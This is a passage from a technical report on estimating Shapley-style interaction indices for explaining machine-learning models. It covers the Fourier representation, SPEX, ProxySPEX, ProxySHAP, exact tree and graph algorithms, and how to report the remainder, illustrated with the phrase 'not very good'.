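| not, very | −2 | −4 | 2 |

In this second fit, a pair contributes minus half its SII whenever exactly one of its members is present. "Not" and "very good" split the same pairs, so they must receive the same prediction, and the best choice is the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5. The other two averages are −2.5 and 2.5. Setting the predictions equal to these averages gives three equations, whose only solution is the SII values of the three pairs, 1.5, −8.5 and 3.5.

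The proof covers pairs in games of four or more features. For larger groups, the method relies on a conjecture that has been checked numerically. It was tested against three sampling methods on seven benchmarks, including DistilBERT with 14 tokens, a small neural network for house prices with 8 features, and artificial games with 20 and 40 features. Its errors were clearly lower than those of all three methods on house prices and bicycle rentals. On DistilBERT, it did about as well for pairs of tokens as SVARM-IQ, which groups the sampled subsets by size and by their overlap with each group of tokens, and it did better for groups of three. A simplified version that fits interactions of all sizes at once was often more accurate with few model runs, but its interaction terms don't converge to the true values as the number of runs grows.

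The regression has one unknown per group, so 100 features require at least 4,950 runs for the pairs alone. *PolySHAP* (2026) lets the analyst choose which interactions to include. It uses the fitted polynomial to estimate Shapley values, so interaction terms are useful even to someone who wants only one number per feature.

### Exact algorithms for trees and graphs

Some models need no sampling, because their form limits which groups can interact. In a decision tree with a fixed baseline, a split matters only if the input and the baseline go different ways. Each leaf then has a set $R$ of features that must be present to reach it and a set $L$ that must be absent. If its value is $c$, its contribution to the game is

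$$c \prod_{i \in R} z_i \prod_{i \in L} (1 - z_i).$$

Multiplying this out gives the leaf's dividends. The scores for "not very good" fit a tree with six leaves that splits on "good", then on "not" and, if "good" is present, on "very". The leaf with "not" and "good" present and "very" absent has the value −6, so it adds −6 to the dividend of the pair "not" and "good" and +6 to that of the whole phrase. The leaf for "good" alone adds another −6 to the pair's dividend, and the leaf for "not" without "good" adds 2. The pair's dividend is therefore −10, as before.

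Thies and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for any index that is a weighted sum of dividends. It computes the exact term for a group in one pass over the tree's leaves. The term is 0 for groups whose members never occur on the same path, so a tree of depth 6 yields at most 15 nonzero pairs per leaf. For an ensemble of trees, a group's term is the sum of its terms in the individual trees.

A similar argument applies to graph neural networks, which process molecules and other networks of nodes. If each node receives information only from nodes within a few steps, and the output is a sum over nodes, the game is a sum of games on small neighbourhoods. A group of nodes that doesn't fit inside one neighbourhood then has a dividend of 0. For a molecule with 30 atoms and neighbourhoods of at most 10, about 31,000 runs of the network are enough, compared with a billion for all subsets. Thies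 and colleagues use GraphSHAP-IQ, an algorithm for such networks, to compute exact values and test estimates against them.

### The Fourier representation

Language models have no such convenient form, but their outputs may still depend mainly on a few combinations of inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for these combinations without listing all the candidates. They write the game in terms of parity instead of AND:

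$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The numbers $F(T)$ are the Fourier coefficients of the game. The term for $T$ changes sign each time one of its members enters or leaves. For the phrase, the coefficients are:

| $T$ | $F(T)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| not | 3.125 |
| very | −0.875 |
| good | −1.375 |
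| not, very | 0.375 |
| not, good | −2.125 |
| very, good | 0.875 |
| not, very, good | −0.375 |

Every index in this report follows from them. For example,

$$\mathrm{BII}(S) = (-2)^s F(S), \qquad a(S) = (-2)^s \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T), \qquad \mathrm{SII}(S) = (-2)^s \sum_{\substack{T \supseteq S \\ t-s \text{ even}}} \frac{F(T)}{t-s+1}.$$

For "not" and "good", the dividend is $4 \times (-2.125 - 0.375) = -10$ and the SII is $4 \times (-2.125) = -8.5$.

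Kang and colleagues prefer this form because it does not amplify noise. If the scores have independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, a coefficient computed from all the scores has an error of $\sigma/2^{n/2}$, compared with the $2^{s/2}\sigma$ found earlier for a dividend. Converting all the coefficients into dividends would bring the noise back, so the benefit depends on dropping the small coefficients.

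For single features, the formula for the SII contains only coefficients of odd-sized sets. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) therefore leaves the coefficients of even-sized sets out of its regression.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX chooses its masks so that a Fourier transform of the scores groups the coefficients into a small number of sums. With 256 suitably related masks, it gives 256 sums, each over a different set of coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.

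SPEX then identifies the set to which that coefficient belongs. It reruns the masks with certain features flipped between present and absent. The coefficient of $T$ changes sign if an odd number of its members are flipped. For the pair "not" and "good", flipping either word alone reverses the sign and flipping "very" leaves it unchanged, so the pattern of signs identifies the pair. Flipping one feature at a time would take $n$ repetitions. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code to choose which features to flip, which takes only about $5\log_2 n$ repetitions and can still identify the set if smaller coefficients in the same bin corrupt a few signs. After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other bins, which may reveal more coefficients, and repeats the search.

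With three collections of 256 masks, this takes 27,648 runs for 37 to 92 features and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. Kang and colleagues tested the method with DistilBERT on film reviews, and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. They used $R^2$ to measure how well each explanation predicted the output on 10,000 new random masks, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

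| Inputs | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | Banzhaf values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | not feasible | 0.48 | −0.23 |

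Ordinary pairwise interaction terms do about as well as SPEX where computing them is feasible. SPEX does better on longer inputs, but even there it leaves almost half the variation on DROP unexplained.

The negative figures for Shapley values are partly due to how the test works. Random masks hide about half the features, and Shapley values always predict an average halfway between the network's outputs on the empty and full inputs. If the network's actual average on half-masked inputs is far from that midpoint, the error can be much larger than the variation the explanation is supposed to predict. In the phrase, the eight scores average 0.375 and the Shapley predictions average −0.5.

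In one case study, the researchers asked the Llama model to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" in a problem about a trolley rolling away from five people. The correct answer is "true", but the model gave it only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in a closing remark about not having stretched. As a check, the researchers deleted the remark, and accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, even though the remark should if anything favour the correct answer.

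SPEX assumes that few Fourier coefficients are significant, which is different from assuming that few dividends are. A pure AND interaction among ten features has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. SPEX would probably miss this interaction, with little effect on the $R^2$. As with the Faith-Banzhaf fit, the interaction affects the output only when all ten features are present, which is true of one mask in 1,024.

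### Learning a stand-in for the network

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of model runs about tenfold. They observed that when a group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. For the largest coefficients that SPEX found in film reviews and image captions, more than 80 per cent of the sets obtained by removing one member also had coefficients among the largest. This pattern is useful even though some of it follows from the algebra, since an AND interaction gives all its subsets coefficients of equal size.

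Boosted decision trees, which add many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. On four datasets with roughly 60 to 500 features per input, ProxySPEX's predictions were on average 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a sparse linear fit. For an input of 256 words, the largest budget in the comparison was 16,384 runs. With the same budgets, SPEX overtook the linear fit only on film reviews. Boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions that Butler and colleagues built from ten five-way parity terms without any of their subsets.

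They also treated 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model as the features and accuracy on 120 history questions as the score. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Using the fitted interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy on new questions than using the linear fit. Removing heads tests a model's internal parts more directly than masking its input does, but it shows only which heads matter together, not what they compute.

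Any stand-in $\hat v$ brings its own errors into the explanation. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, deals with them by using linearity:

$$I_v(S) = I_{\hat v}(S) + I_{v - \hat v}(S).$$

The method computes the interaction terms of the boosted-tree approximation $\hat v$ exactly, then corrects them by estimating the terms of the difference $v - \hat v$ with SHAP-IQ's sampling formula. If the trees fit well, the differences are small, which reduces the sampling variance. But the variance still grows with $n^{s-1}$, and the correction can make the estimates less accurate. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

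Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a method that fits trees, but the advantage also held for image, language and graph networks. On 200 image-caption pairs with 60 to 72 features each, ProxySHAP without its correction explained CLIP better than Baniecki and colleagues' regression, using 1,000 to 100,000 runs. The correction took about ten times as long there and brought no improvement.

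### Software

The open-source Python library *shapiq* (2024) implements many of these estimators. The choice of index restricts the choice of method:

| Estimator | SII and adjusted SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ | yes | yes | largest groups only |
| Random orders | yes | yes, with a separate procedure | no |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | yes | no | no |
| Faith-Shap regression | no | no | yes |

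Thies and colleagues built their benchmark on the library and report that their tree algorithm supports up to ten indices.

### What to do with the remainder

An index can satisfy interaction efficiency in theory while the printed list of terms has the wrong total. The difference is the remainder:

$$r = v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{S \text{ listed}} \hat I(S).$$

It costs only two runs to measure, on the full and the empty input. For a list of Fourier coefficients, its origin is easy to trace. Subtracting the representation of $v(\varnothing)$ from that of $v(N)$ leaves

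$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) = -2 \sum_{t \text{ odd}} F(T),$$

so only omitted or misestimated coefficients of odd-sized sets affect the total. Suppose we drop the two smallest nonconstant coefficients of the phrase, 0.375 for "not" and "very" and −0.375 for all three words. The remaining ones predict the eight scores with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Yet the dividends computed from them sum to −1.75 instead of −1, so the remainder is 0.75, three quarters of the size of the output being explained.

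It is safest to print the remainder on its own line. If an analyst computes all 5,050 terms but shows only the ten largest, that line should give the sum of the other 5,040. Regression with an exact constraint makes the remainder zero by moving the error into the terms, so a zero remainder is not evidence that the terms are accurate. The exact total of SHAP-IQ's estimates is not evidence of accuracy either. It is better to check how well the terms predict the output on new masks and how much they vary over repeated samples.

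If the terms must add up, an analysis should state how it distributes the remainder, because each method has a drawback. Equal shares would add 0.25 to each word of the phrase but would also give credit to a word that has no effect. Shares proportional to each term's size keep zero terms at zero but violate linearity. Refitting the listed terms to match the outputs for the full and empty inputs exactly avoids both problems if the list is fixed in advance, though it can worsen the predictions for the other subsets.
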